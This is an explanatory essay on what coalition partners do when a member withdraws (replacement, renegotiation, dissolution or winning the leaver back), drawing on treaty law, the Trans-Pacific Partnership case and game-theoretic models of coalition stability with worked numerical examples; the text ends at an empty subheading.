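# How coalition partners respond when a member withdraws: replacement or a renegotiated smaller agreement

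## What withdrawal means and what the remaining partners can do

Twelve Pacific Rim countries signed a trade agreement, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, in February 2016. In January 2017 the largest of them, the United States, told the others that it would not ratify the agreement. The other eleven signed a slightly modified pact in March 2018. They froze 20 of the original provisions and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TPP* (2018), could reinstate them if the United States came back.

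Partners in treaties, coalition governments and business alliances all face some version of the choice those eleven made. When one member leaves, the rest can find another party to fill the gap, settle for a smaller agreement among themselves, or do something else. A member thinking of leaving has to predict their response, because what it gains by leaving depends on what they do. A response that limits the damage after an exit may therefore also make leaving more attractive beforehand.

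A coalition is a group of parties that act together under an agreement, which need not include everyone. The economists Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, define it by how its members behave, coordinating with one another and dealing noncooperatively with everyone else. The leaver is the member that withdraws, whether or not it broke any rule by withdrawing, and the remaining partners are the members that stay in the agreement.

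### Withdrawal, breach, suspension and expulsion

Withdrawal is a member's own decision to end its membership and, from the day it takes effect, its duty to perform. For treaties between states, the general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. A state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, the state must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. The state remains bound by debts and duties that arose before it left. In practice, withdrawal is less restricted than these rules suggest. In Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas write that they know of no organisation that refused to let a member leave,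 even where its treaty didn't mention withdrawal.

A member that breaches a treaty is still a member. The Convention provides remedies only for a "material" breach, which means either violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or repudiating the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit. A state that leaves in defiance of the exit rules can therefore be in material breach. A lawful withdrawal is not a breach, so it gives the other parties no such remedies. After a material breach, the other parties may, if unanimous, suspend or terminate the treaty, either with the state in breach alone or among all of them. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and that state without waiting for the rest.

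Unlike withdrawal, suspension and expulsion are decisions made by the other members. A suspended member loses its vote or its seat at meetings for a time, often with stated conditions for getting them back, while expulsion is meant to be permanent. Governments use the two words interchangeably, and only a few expulsions have lasted. Mańko (2023) reports in *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations*, written for the European Parliament's research service, that some lawyers read the Convention's article on material breach as a legal basis for either.

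Good Authority reports 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022. Half of the states that withdrew later returned, as did almost 80 per cent of those suspended. The gap is not surprising, since partners who suspend a member usually set the terms of its return, whereas a member that withdraws chooses when and why to leave.

### Five responses

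By default, the remaining partners carry on under the same obligations as before. Treaty law tends to support this. Unless its text provides otherwise, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force.

The partners can instead renegotiate, changing their own obligations or shares to suit a smaller membership. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it, so one reluctant partner cannot block a new agreement among the others. But that partner can stay on the old terms, which may leave the group with two sets of obligations.

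Replacement means that an outside party takes over the leaver's seat, or only its function, and the agreement keeps roughly its old scope. The outside party can take the seat by becoming a member and paying the leaver's dues. It can also take over just the function, for example by running the leaver's laboratory as a contractor, without having to become a member. In either case the newcomer must agree to take part, since a treaty creates no obligation for a state that has not consented to it.

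The partners may also dissolve the agreement. In the working paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one in six withdrawals was followed by the death of the organisation. The withdrawals did not necessarily cause these deaths. In their statistical tests, they find no general effect from a single member's exit, though the risk does rise as a larger share of members leaves. One reason they give for the survival of most organisations is that reworking an existing institution takes fewer resources than designing a new one.

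Finally, the partners can try to win the leaver back. A state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, and most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) advise partners not to treat an announcement as settled, because withdrawal is often a last attempt to bargain for changes. On this reading, the partners are still negotiating during the notice period. By some calculations, they write, states never carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave.

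The partners' chances of winning back a member that leaves depend on how hard its exit is to undo. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, takes the case of a region that stays out of a pollution agreement. If it builds dirty factories from scratch, it would have to tear them down to join later, whereas if it could add pollution controls to its existing plant, it can join later at moderate cost. Where exit is reversible, Ray sees two ways to bring the leaver in. The partners can offer it better terms, or they can commit to breaking up their own group so that it can no longer benefit from their efforts without contributing.

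Partners can also combine these responses. The eleven Pacific countries renegotiated the agreement, but they froze provisions instead of deleting them, which made it easier for the member that left to return.

### Who gets the benefit, and who else could provide it

Which response makes sense depends mostly on two facts about the agreement. The first is whether outsiders share in the benefit. Cleaner air reaches everybody, including those who did nothing to clean it, and economists call such a benefit non-excludable. The FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, puts protection of the global climate in this class and expects countries acting in their own interest to supply too little of it. A members' database is excludable because the partners can close the leaver's account.

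The incentive to leave differs between the two cases. When countries cooperate over a shared resource, each would earn even more by free-riding on the remaining cooperators (Barrett, 1994, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*). A firm that leaves the database saves its fee but loses the data. Many agreements combine features of both cases. For example, a club of vaccine researchers can keep its results to itself and still slow an epidemic for everyone. Spillovers, the effects of an agreement on outsiders, can also be harmful. A customs union that sets tariffs to suit itself may hurt the countries that sell into it, and a member that leaves becomes one of those countries.

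Spillovers also complicate the theory, because what a group of parties can obtain then depends on how the outsiders group themselves. Without spillovers, a single number can describe what each group can obtain on its own, and game theorists call the full list of these numbers a characteristic function. With spillovers, they need a partition function, which gives each group's worth under every possible arrangement of the outsiders. Ray is scathing about forcing problems with spillovers into characteristic-function form. The usual conversion assumes that outsiders will do as much harm as they can to any group that breaks away, and there is no reason to expect that.

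What the remaining partners can do also depends on whether anyone else can supply what the leaver supplied. Money is the easiest to replace. Votes in a parliament are nearly as easy, since a government short of a majority can get them from any party willing to support it. But only the country that left can cut its own emissions, and a newcomer to a database cannot bring records that only the leaver held.

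A database that loses one ordinary subscriber can replace it fairly easily, because outsiders must join to get access and one subscriber is much like another. A clean-air treaty that loses its largest polluter will find replacement much harder, because outsiders benefit from cleaner air without joining and a new member is unlikely to have as much pollution to cut.

### Payoffs and stability

Comparing the responses requires two terms from game theory. A payoff is a party's benefit minus its costs, so a country that values cleaner air at 10 and spends 4 on filters has a payoff of 6. An outside option is what a party gets if it makes no deal with the group. For a small political party in government, that might be time in opposition or a place in another coalition.

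An agreement is binding if the parties will carry it out once they have signed, as with two firms whose contract a court will enforce. It is self-enforcing if no outside authority enforces it and it lasts only while each member prefers to keep it. Environmental treaties are self-enforcing, since no country can be forced to join one and signatories can leave. The term is slightly misleading because, as McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) point out in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, this literature uses it to describe whether members stay and leaves aside how to make them do what they promised.

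Internal stability means that no member gains by leaving, given what it expects the others to do next. A database club is internally stable if the fee is lower than what each member would pay to get the same data elsewhere. External stability means that no outsider gains by joining. The club is externally stable if every firm outside it values the data at less than the fee. A firm that leaves the club loses access whatever the others do, so its expectations about them hardly matter. Expectations matter a great deal in a clean-air treaty, because a member that leaves does well if the rest keep cutting emissions and badly if they stop.

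### Six parties and a shared benefit

A six-party version of a public-goods model in Ray illustrates these quantities. The parties are regions and the shared benefit is pollution control. Each party gains 1 for every unit of effort that any party, including itself, makes. A party that makes q units of effort loses q²/2, so each extra unit adds a larger loss than the one before.

A party acting alone counts only its own gain and chooses q to maximize q − q²/2. The next unit is worth 1 and costs q, so the party stops at q = 1.

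Each member of a coalition of k parties counts the other members' gains as well as its own. A unit of effort by one member is worth 1 to each of the k members, so each member chooses the effort q that maximizes kq − q²/2. The solution is q = k, which means each member puts in more effort when the coalition is larger.

Total effort is then k × k from the members plus 1 from each of the 6 − k outsiders, which comes to k² − k + 6. Everyone receives that amount. Subtracting each party's own cost, k²/2 for a member and 1/2 for an outsider, gives the two payoffs:

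- member: k²/2 − k + 6
- outsider: k² − k + 5.5

Everybody gets 5.5 with no cooperation (k = 1) and 18 with all six in the coalition. If one leaves and the other five stay together, total effort is 26, and each remaining partner gets 26 − 12.5 = 13.5.

That 13.5 already reflects a renegotiation, because the five have lowered their effort from 6 to 5 to suit the smaller group. If they had stayed at 6, total effort would have been 31 and each would have kept 31 − 18 = 13.

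Ray assumes that parties can make binding agreements at no cost and that everyone knows everything relevant. He believes neither assumption, but uses them to isolate the bargaining over who joins whom. The example makes both assumptions too, so members keep their promises for as long as they are members, though any of them may leave. It is also an extreme case, because nobody can be excluded from the benefit and the parties are so alike that no one's contribution is special. Outsiders always make an effort of 1, because a unit of effort is worth 1 to them however much the others do. If each extra unit were worth less as total effort rose, outsiders would do less when the coalition did more. The example also has no seventh party, so a replacement would have to come from outside the model.

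Winning a leaver back is tempting but risky. In the example, six parties in one coalition share 108 equally, so each has 18. If one leaves and the other five stay together, the total falls to 93, of which the leaver gets 25.5 and the others get 13.5 each. The five could offer the leaver 25.5 to return and keep 16.5 each, which is 1.5 less than they had before it left but more than they have without it. This would make sense if it didn't affect what the five did next. But each of them could now expect to gain 7.5 over its original share by leaving and being coaxed back, and the group cannot pay all six parties 25.5 out of 108.

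## Predicting how the remaining partners will react

In the six-party example, the leaver does well only because the other five stay together. If they stopped cooperating, it would get 5.5, which is 12.5 less than it had as a member.

Economists have made very different assumptions about how the remaining partners will react, and their views on how large an agreement can be depend heavily on those assumptions. *Stable Coalitions*, a review of the theory, reports predictions ranging from a coalition of a few signatories to full cooperation. The predictions vary with what parties expect of each other, who may join, the order in which they move and the shape of their payoffs.

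### Holding together or falling apart

The simplest assumption is that the remaining partners stay together and re-optimise, choosing the efforts that best suit the smaller group. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace the tests of internal and external stability to 1983 work by d'Aspremont and colleagues on price-fixing cartels. Barrett (1994) and Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) applied these tests to environmental treaties and found that, without extra incentives, typically only two or three countries sign. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) found that at most four countries sign, however many there are, when costs and benefits are quadratic, as this literature often assumes.

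The six-party example gives much the same answer. A member of a group of k compares its payoff with what it would get outside a group of k − 1:

| Members | Payoff inside | Payoff after leaving, if the rest re-optimise | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 25.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

Members gain by leaving any group larger than three. They are indifferent in a group of three and prefer to stay in a group of two.

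Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz (1983) compared this assumption with its opposite. In both of their models, each party names the coalition it wants to belong to. In the delta model, parties that named the same coalition end up together, even if another party they included chose differently. In the gamma model, a coalition forms only if every party in it named it. Otherwise, the parties that named it each end up alone. In a three-party example from Abe's *Stable Coalition Structures* (2019), parties 1 and 2 both name the coalition of all three, while party 3 names only itself and party 2. Parties 1 and 2 form a coalition in the delta model, but all three parties end up alone in the gamma model.

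In these models, only the leaver's former partners react. Suppose eight parties form two trios and a pair, and one member of each trio leaves to form a new pair together. In the gamma model, the four parties they left behind each end up alone, but the original pair stays together.

Chander and Tulkens used a similar assumption to argue that full cooperation on pollution can last. They worked with the core, which is the set of ways to divide the gains from full cooperation that no group of parties could improve on by leaving. Whether a group could do better by leaving depends on how the remaining parties would react. In Chander and Tulkens's version, the gamma-core, the remaining parties act alone, and each does the best it can for itself. Ray had complained that the usual way of building a characteristic function assumes they would try to hurt the group that left.

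On this assumption, no group gains by leaving the six-party agreement. Five parties that left together would get 13.5 each, and smaller groups would get less, down to 5.5 for one party leaving alone. An equal division among all six gives each party 18, so it is in the gamma-core. The table above uses the same payoffs but assumes a different reaction, and there the agreement shrinks to three members or two.

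### A cartel that is not worth leaving

*Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, by Ray, works through a case in which we can't assume either reaction. The published version is in Ray and Vohra's *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (1999). Three firms sell the same product, and each unit costs them c to make. The price is A − bx, where x is the total quantity on the market, so the price falls as they sell more.

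When m independent sellers each choose their best quantity given what the others sell, each supplies (A − c)/(b(m + 1)) and earns a margin of (A − c)/(m + 1) per unit. Each seller's profit is therefore K/(m + 1)², where K = (A − c)²/b. Firms in a cartel set their output jointly, so they count as one seller.

If all three firms join the cartel, there is one seller, which earns K/4, or K/12 per firm when split equally. Suppose one firm leaves and expects the other two to stay together. There would then be two sellers earning K/9 each, and K/9 is more than K/12, so leaving looks profitable.

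The two firms left in the cartel share K/9, which gives them K/18 each. If either breaks away, there are three sellers and each earns K/16. Since K/16 is more than K/18, the pair splits. The firm that left first also ends up with K/16, which is less than the K/12 it had in the cartel. If K is 144, that firm earned 12 in the cartel, hoped to earn 16 by leaving, and ends up with 9.

The pair splits because limiting sales is no longer worthwhile for the two firms. It keeps the price up, but the leaver sells as much as it likes at that price. Unequal shares would not keep the pair together, since the firm with the smaller share would have even more reason to leave. This result depends on Ray and Vohra's assumption that the leaver never returns. If the two firms expected it back next month, they might stay together.

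Ray and Vohra contrast this with three parties that provide a public good. Each gets 1 if all three cooperate. If one leaves and the others continue, the leaver gets 2 and the others get 0.25 each. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 0. The two remaining parties lose three quarters of their payoff but still prefer 0.25 to nothing, so they keep cooperating and the leaver gains. At least one member of the full agreement must get less than 2, and Ray and Vohra find it hard to see how the group could avoid losing that member.

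In both cases a member gains by leaving if the other two stay together. They will stay together if their payoffs are higher that way than apart, however much the exit hurt them. In 1997, Ray and Vohra built this reasoning into a general theory of what they call equilibrium binding agreements. In their theory, a group can break into smaller groups, but a further split counts as a threat only if the parties making it would still gain once any later splits are counted. This test gives the gamma reaction for the cartel and the delta reaction for the public good.

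### One of five members leaves

The six-party example falls between these two cases. Suppose A, B, C, D and E have an agreement and F is outside it. Each member makes an effort of 5 and gets 13.5. Then A leaves and cuts its effort to 1.

If the other four carry on unchanged, they supply 4 × 5 = 20 units of effort, and A and F add 1 each. Everybody benefits from all 22 units, so A gets 22 minus 0.5 for its own effort, or 21.5.

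If the four re-optimise, they cut their effort to 4 each. Total effort is then 16 + 2 = 18, and A gets 17.5.

B may then leave too. If so, C, D and E would each make an effort of 3, for a total of 9 + 3 = 12, and A and B would each get 11.5.

If the agreement dissolves altogether, six parties make an effort of 1 each and A gets 5.5.

| Reaction to A's exit | Total effort | A's payoff | Payoff of each party still in the agreement |
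|---|---|---|---|
| Four carry on unchanged | 22 | 21.5 | 9.5 |
| Four re-optimise | 18 | 17.5 | 10 |
| B leaves too, three remain | 12 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| The agreement dissolves | 6 | 5.5 | none left; all get 5.5 |

A had 13.5, so it gains from leaving if the other four stay together and loses if even one of them also leaves. None of the four reactions includes recruiting a replacement, which would change A's calculation again.

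A would most like the four remaining partners to carry on unchanged, and they plausibly could for a while. The old obligations usually still bind them, and they may have already paid for equipment or staff. But each of them gets 9.5 this way and could get 10 by cutting back, so A should not count on this lasting.

An agreement re-optimised for four partners is also unlikely to last, because B gains 1.5 by leaving if C, D and E stay. That makes the move to three credible. C gets 7.5 whether it stays in the group of three or leaves the other two as a pair, so these payoffs alone don't explain why the group would shrink no further. A small exit cost, such as a lawyer's bill, is enough to make C stay.

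This tie matters a great deal to A. Suppose that C would leave whenever it was indifferent. B would then expect its own exit to lead to a group of two, giving it a payoff of 7.5. It would stay in the group of four, where it gets 10. With B staying, A would get 17.5 by leaving, so it would leave. A's choice therefore depends on whether C, two exits later, would face even a small cost of leaving, such as a lawyer's bill. Because the result is so sensitive, the exact stopping point is not a reliable guide in any real negotiation.

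A and B might also return. Neither would return alone, because each gets 11.5 outside and would get only 10 in a group of four. If they returned together, they would restore the group of five and get 13.5 each. A would then have the same payoff as before it left, minus whatever it spent on leaving and returning, so it would still have no reason to leave.

### Would the partners really dissolve the agreement?

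Dissolution would deter A most strongly, but B, C, D and E have little reason to go through with it, because they get 10 each as a group of four and 5.5 each alone. Once A had gone, all four would rather drop the threat, so it is not renegotiation-proof. According to Grabisch and colleagues, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis call the expectation of complete collapse phobic and consider it as unrealistic as the optimistic belief that the others will stay exactly as they are. In Ray and Vohra's numerical public-good example, the remaining parties also do better by staying together.

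Chander and Tulkens's assumption that the remaining partners split up can be defended if none of them has to choose this. In Hart and Kurz's gamma model, a coalition exists only if every party on its list agrees to it, so when one leaves, the others no longer have an agreement. Until they signed a new one, each would act alone, and a party that expected the other three to keep acting alone could not do better on its own. All four would dislike this outcome but could be stuck in it for some time.

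How quickly the remaining partners can agree on a new text depends on how easily they can coordinate. Four governments with a permanent secretariat could probably sign a replacement within months. A large group that took ten years to agree on its first text might never agree on a second. The gamma assumption therefore seems more reasonable for large groups with weak institutions, and for agreements that lapse automatically when a member leaves.

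Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, replace the choice between the two assumptions with probabilities. A group considering leaving assigns a probability to each way the others might group themselves, then uses these probabilities to calculate its average payoff. If the group is certain that the others will all act alone, the result is the gamma case, and if it is certain that they will form a single group, the result is the delta case. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos offer this as a rule of thumb for parties that cannot work out what the others will do. That reasonably describes most parties in a large agreement, since four remaining partners can group themselves in 15 ways and ten can do so in 115,975.

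A can use this approach to work out how confident it needs to be that the other four will stay together. If it thinks they will either re-optimise together or dissolve, its expected payoff is 17.5p + 5.5(1 − p), where p is the probability that they stay together. This exceeds 13.5 only when p is above two thirds, so the remaining partners could deter A by making it believe there was at least a one-in-three chance of dissolution. If A thinks the worst that can happen is that B follows it out, its expected payoff is 17.5p + 11.5(1 − p), and any p above one third is enough.

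Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove that when all parties are alike, full cooperation with equal shares can survive if would-be leavers are pessimistic enough. A party leaving alone must think it fairly unlikely that the others will stay together, and leavers must become more pessimistic as the number of parties grows. They justify the second condition by the difficulty of coordinating many outsiders. They do not require these beliefs to match what the others actually do, so the result shows which beliefs would hold an agreement together but not whether a real member would have them.

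All of this applies to agreements that benefit outsiders. Where cooperation harms outsiders, as a customs union can, the leaver would instead be worst off if its former partners stayed together and best off if they split up, so threatening to dissolve the agreement would encourage it to leave.

### How far ahead parties look

Farsighted stability assumes that each party looks beyond its own move to the whole chain of reactions that would follow. In Michael Chwe's 1994 version, a situation is stable if no group can start a chain of moves that ends in an outcome all the group's members prefer. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis applied the idea to environmental treaties. A country thinking of leaving considers who else would leave or join as a result, and the final group may be of any size.

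With a small exit cost, the six-party example can be solved from the bottom up:

- Three members stay together, because of the tie.
- Four do not. One of them can leave, see the other three hold, and get 11.5 instead of 10.
- Five do. A leaver would get 17.5 at first, but a second member would then leave and bring it down to 11.5, below the 13.5 it had.
- Six do not. A leaver can count on the other five to stay together, and gets 25.5 instead of 18.

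Foresight therefore makes the group of five stable, although a member that looked only one step ahead would leave it. Foresight does not stabilize the group of six, because a member can leave and expect the other five to stay together. The prospect of further exits protects an agreement only if the agreement would be unstable after the first one.

One problem with assuming unlimited foresight is that it ignores time. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, points out that these stability concepts contain no discounting, probabilities or path. In the example, A gets 17.5 a year while the other four stay together, 4 more than it had before leaving. Once B leaves too, A gets 11.5 a year, 2 less than it had before leaving. If A doesn't discount the future, it gains from leaving if the four stay together for more than a third of the time it cares about. With nine years left, A would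 regret leaving only if B left within three years. A waiting period before withdrawal takes effect delays B's exit as well as A's.

The theory also leaves open which of the four will follow A, because their payoffs are identical. The predicted group of three forms only if exactly one of them leaves. Each would gain 1.5 by being the only one to leave and lose 2.5 if another left instead. If two leave at once, only a pair remains, and the two that left get 7.5 each instead of the 10 they would have had if both had stayed. If each waits for another to move, nobody leaves and A keeps its 17.5.

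Heitzig has a related worry about his own model, which assumes that all parties share the same correct beliefs about how events will unfold. He calls this a strong coordination requirement and thinks it is even harder to justify for independently designed software agents than for diplomats. The framework in Ray and Vohra's 2013 survey allows parties to be farsighted or short-sighted, and each party judges a move by the process it expects to follow. Using it means finding out how far ahead a particular member looks, since a government with an election next year may care only about the 17.5.

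### What an exit cost changes

A tiny exit cost settled the tie at three. Grabisch and colleagues study larger exit costs, which could be money or damage to a country's reputation. In their numerical example, three of the four countries suffer from pollution. Countries join or leave one at a time, and the more a country stands to gain from a move, the more likely it is to make it.

With no exit cost, only pairs of countries harmed by pollution form lasting coalitions. If all four countries start in one coalition, the unharmed country leaves first, because it gets 4.50 outside and 3.08 inside. One of the other three then leaves for a gain of about 0.14, and the remaining two stay.

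The four-country coalition becomes stable once leaving costs at least 1.424, which is what the unharmed country would otherwise gain by leaving. But about 81 per cent of runs that start with no agreement still end with a coalition of only two countries, because an exit cost doesn't give any country a reason to join. This is discouraging for countries still negotiating a treaty, but less so for partners that already have one, since they start in the coalition that the exit cost stabilises.

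The threat to unravel would not deter the unharmed country from leaving. Its payoff outside is 4.50 however the other three group themselves, because it loses nothing when they pollute more. The threat deters only a member that values what the others produce, so the partners would need an exit cost or a better share to keep this country in. An exit cost of 0.5 would be too small to do that, though it would be enough to keep the other three together after it left.

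In this model each country looks one step ahead, so raising the exit cost can only make an existing coalition more stable. With farsighted parties that is no longer true. Suppose that every party leaving the six-party example pays an exit cost of c:

| Exit cost | Does a group of five hold? | Does a group of six hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, below 1.5 | Yes | No |
| Between 1.5 and 4 | No | Yes |
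| Between 4 and 7.5 | Yes | No |
| Above 7.5 | Yes | Yes |

If leaving costs 2, B stays when A leaves, because B would gain only 1.5 by following. A can therefore leave the group of five knowing that the other four will stay together, and it gets 17.5 − 2 = 15.5 instead of 13.5. If leaving cost only 1, B would follow A out, so A would stay.

A group of six benefits from the same cost. If one member leaves, a second will too, because a group of five is not stable. The first to leave then gets 15.5, less than the 18 it had in the group of six.

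These thresholds apply to six identical parties with perfect foresight, so no real agreement will reproduce them. But the mechanism does not depend on the exact numbers. A charge that applies to everyone affects both the member thinking of leaving and the members it expects to follow it out, and the two effects can oppose each other.

### Agreements inside agreements

The examples so far each involve a single agreement whose members can leave one at a time. Heitzig looks at agreements that contain other agreements, and his main illustration is linked carbon markets. A few countries link their markets, and their bloc then signs a wider agreement with others. If the bloc breaks up, the wider agreement also ends, because one of its signatories no longer exists. Signing an agreement requires everyone's consent. Heitzig considers two rules for ending an agreement. Under the first, a single member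 can end it, and under the second, everyone in the outermost agreement it would bring down must consent.

He proves that, under either rule, an agreement covering all the parties lasts once reached, however patient they are. His argument for the single-member rule is that a member that cancels the full agreement returns everybody to the position they were in before signing, and a member that breaks up an inner bloc could have broken it up before signing. A member that expected to gain from either move would have refused to sign.

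This result is much more encouraging than those for single agreements, but it rests on two restrictive assumptions. The first is that nothing changes after the parties sign, whereas real members often leave because something has changed, such as their government. The second is that one member cannot withdraw while the others stay coordinated, a case Heitzig lists among the problems still to be solved. A member of a five-party agreement can therefore leave only by ending the whole agreement, which is the gamma reaction again, this time built into the model's rules.

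His results on reaching full agreement are less reassuring, and they are relevant to a member that leaves hoping to return on better terms. In one of his computed examples, four firms with different costs can form a cartel. The least efficient firm gets 4.31 if all four sign at once. If it stays out while the other three sign, it gets 4.33, but if it then joins their cartel, it gets 4.97. Most of what it gains by holding out comes from the terms on which the others let it in. The parties divide the gains from each new agreement by comparing it with the situation just before they signed, and by then the firm's position outside the cartel has improved.

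Holding out becomes more attractive when the parties lose less from delay. Heitzig finds that patience can delay full agreement, because patient parties lose little from a period without it and can wait for a better share. Faster negotiations have the same effect, because each round of holding out takes less time. He has not been able to determine whether, in the hardest case, the parties must eventually reach full agreement.

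## Finding a replacement and the price of entry

When A left the five-party agreement, one other party, F, was already outside it. The remaining partners, B, C, D and E, could ask F to take A's place. F would then face the same comparison that A had just made.

### Staying and joining are the same decision

An outsider deciding whether to join a group of k − 1 compares the same two payoffs as a member deciding whether to leave a group of k. Each compares being inside the group of k with being outside the group of k − 1. If the parties are identical and expect the same reactions from everyone else, the outsider wants to join exactly when a member would want to stay. Karp and Sakamoto (2018) write the conditions for joining and staying as one inequality in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, and assume that an indifferent party joins.

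An outsider will therefore want a seat if a member in the same position would want to keep it, but not if that member would rather leave. A left because it expected 17.5 outside, compared with 13.5 as a member. Unfortunately for the partners, F faces the same two payoffs, so it has no reason to take A's seat.

The price of replacing A therefore depends on why it left. If any party in A's position would have gained by leaving, the partners will have to pay its successor. If A left for a reason specific to it, such as a change of government, an outsider may value membership as A once did. Suppose only three of the six parties have an agreement and one leaves after an election. An outsider gets 7.5 whether or not it joins the remaining two, so the slightest inducement will bring it in.

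The rule is more helpful when the benefit is excludable. Suppose a database is worth 10 a year to each of many similar firms, membership costs 7, and the club has been limiting its numbers. When a member closes down, any outside firm would gain 3 by taking its place. The club doesn't have to pay anyone to join and could charge the newcomer almost 10.

### What it costs to bring F in

The entry price is the least a newcomer will accept, in money or concessions, to join. F's entry price is 17.5 − 13.5 = 4, the same amount A gained by leaving. If F joins, each of the four partners goes from 10 to 13.5, a total gain of 14, which is enough to pay F's price.

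| Members left | Outsider's payoff if it stays out | Outsider's payoff if it joins | Entry price | Partners' total gain before paying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 3 |

If the four partners share the cost equally, each pays 1 and ends up with 12.5, which is 2.5 more than without a replacement and 1 less than before A left. But F may hold out for more than 4, since the partners would be better off with F at any price below 14. If they agree on the midpoint between 4 and 14, F gets 9 and each partner is left with 11.25.

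The partners may also have trouble raising the money. Each gains 3.5 from F's arrival whoever pays for it, so each would prefer the other three to pay. No partner would pay the 4 alone, because that would leave it with 9.5 instead of 10.

These payoffs are for a single period, so the partners have to keep paying F for as long as they want it to stay. If they paid only once, when F joined, F could take the money and leave.

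Paying F also does nothing to keep the others in. A partner that contributes 1 gets 12.5 and would get 17.5 by leaving if the rest stayed together, so its gain from leaving has risen from 4 to 5. Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi (2012) propose ways of sharing the gains from cooperation that stabilise the best of the "potentially stable" coalitions, which are those with enough to give every member what it would get by leaving on its own. The group of five does not qualify, because its members have 67.5 between them and would need 87.5. The four partners can therefore afford F's entry price only if something other than money keeps them in the agreement.

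So far F has assumed that the four will stay together without it. If F's refusal would lead B to leave too, only three members would remain and F would get 11.5. F would then join without payment, since joining gives it 13.5. If F thinks the four will stay together with probability p, and otherwise shrink to three, its entry price is 6p − 2. This price is 1 when p is one half, and F will join for nothing once p falls to one third.

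The partners therefore have a reason to show F how fragile their agreement is. The danger is real, since B gains 1.5 by leaving a group of four. A club that sells access to data has a reason to hide its fragility, because newcomers will pay less if they think the club is about to close.

### Two outsiders and one empty seat

Here a second candidate can raise the payment F requires to join, although competition should lower it. The second candidate is A, which is now an outsider and could return. Suppose that B will leave unless A or F joins, and that the resulting groups are final. If neither joins, A and F get 11.5 each. If one joins, it gets 13.5 and the other gets 25.5. If both join, they get 18 each.

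A and F would each join if it knew the other was staying out, but not if it knew the other was joining. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. If they decide once, independently, and neither can predict the other's choice, each joins with a probability of about 21 per cent in equilibrium. There is then about a 62 per cent chance that neither joins and B leaves.

Karp and Sakamoto see the same difficulty in environmental negotiations. Outsiders may know that a larger agreement would be better for everyone, themselves included, and still wait for another outsider to join first.

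Foresight also protects the group of five less when a replacement is possible. A stayed because it expected that if it left, B would follow, leaving A with 11.5. With F able to step in, A's average payoff in the game of chicken is 14.4, slightly more than the 13.5 it has as a member.

A does much better if F is certain to replace it. A is then the only party outside a group of five and gets 25.5, as F did before A left. This is 12 more than A had as a member and 4 more than it would get if the other four carried on unchanged, which was the best for A of the reactions considered earlier.

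A could even pay F's entry price of 4 and keep 21.5, but the partners can't make it do so unless it agreed to before leaving. Once A has gone, the four remaining partners are better off paying F, but doing so also shows B what a member gets by leaving when someone else takes over its work.

### How many belong, and who

All these comparisons depend on the size of the group, not on who is in it. If the parties are identical, the theory can therefore predict that three of the six will cooperate, but not which three, because all 20 possible trios are equally stable.

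This makes no difference if the parties meet only once, but Karp and Sakamoto show that it makes a large difference if they keep meeting, because a member of today's agreement may free-ride on the next one. In their model, each period begins with the agreement inherited from the last. The agreement continues if every party wants to keep it. Otherwise, talks reopen and produce a new group, whose members nobody can predict. No party can commit itself for more than one period, and there are no fines or payments between parties.

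With quadratic costs, their payoffs are the same as in the six-party example, apart from a constant. A member of a group of three gets 7.5. If the parties drew lots for the three places, each could expect 9.5, the average over members and outsiders. Members therefore leave a group of three as soon as they can, hoping to be outside the next one. If the parties are impatient, a new group of three forms every period, indefinitely.

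Patient parties can also form a larger group that lasts if they have the right expectations about what new talks would bring. Suppose there are six parties, and each values a payoff next period at nine tenths of the same payoff now. Under Karp and Sakamoto's formula, a group of five can then last only if the chance that new talks would produce another group of five is between about 1 and 13 per cent.

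Both limits come from A's decision. If A leaves, it gets 17.5 for one period. If another group of five is likely, A risks little by forcing new talks, and may end up outside that group, so it leaves. If another group of five is almost impossible, the other four would rather keep their smaller agreement than start again, so A can leave safely. A stays only if the others are hopeful enough to scrap the group of four and A is not too confident about what comes next. Karp and Sakamoto call this "sober optimism".

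In their calculations for 15 countries, if next period's payoffs count 0.7 times as much as today's, a group of seven can last only if the chance that new talks produce a group of that size is between 10.7 and 11.3 per cent. Governments seem unlikely to hold such precise expectations, or to keep them after an election. The range generally widens as governments give future payoffs more weight, and full cooperation becomes possible once next period's payoffs count more than about 0.86 times as much as today's.

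In this model, the remaining members dissolve the agreement rather than recruit a replacement directly. Everyone then draws again, so A's place may go to F or back to A. Karp and Sakamoto argue that inviting outsiders to fill out a small agreement would not work, because the outsiders would wait for each other to join. Once membership was under discussion, current members might also leave and hope that someone else would replace them.

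They also assume that parties lose nothing by reopening talks and that a failed agreement does not change anyone's expectations about the next one. They defend the second assumption as neutral, since a failure could make parties either more or less hopeful. A group that has just lost a member seems more likely to become less hopeful.

### When candidates differ

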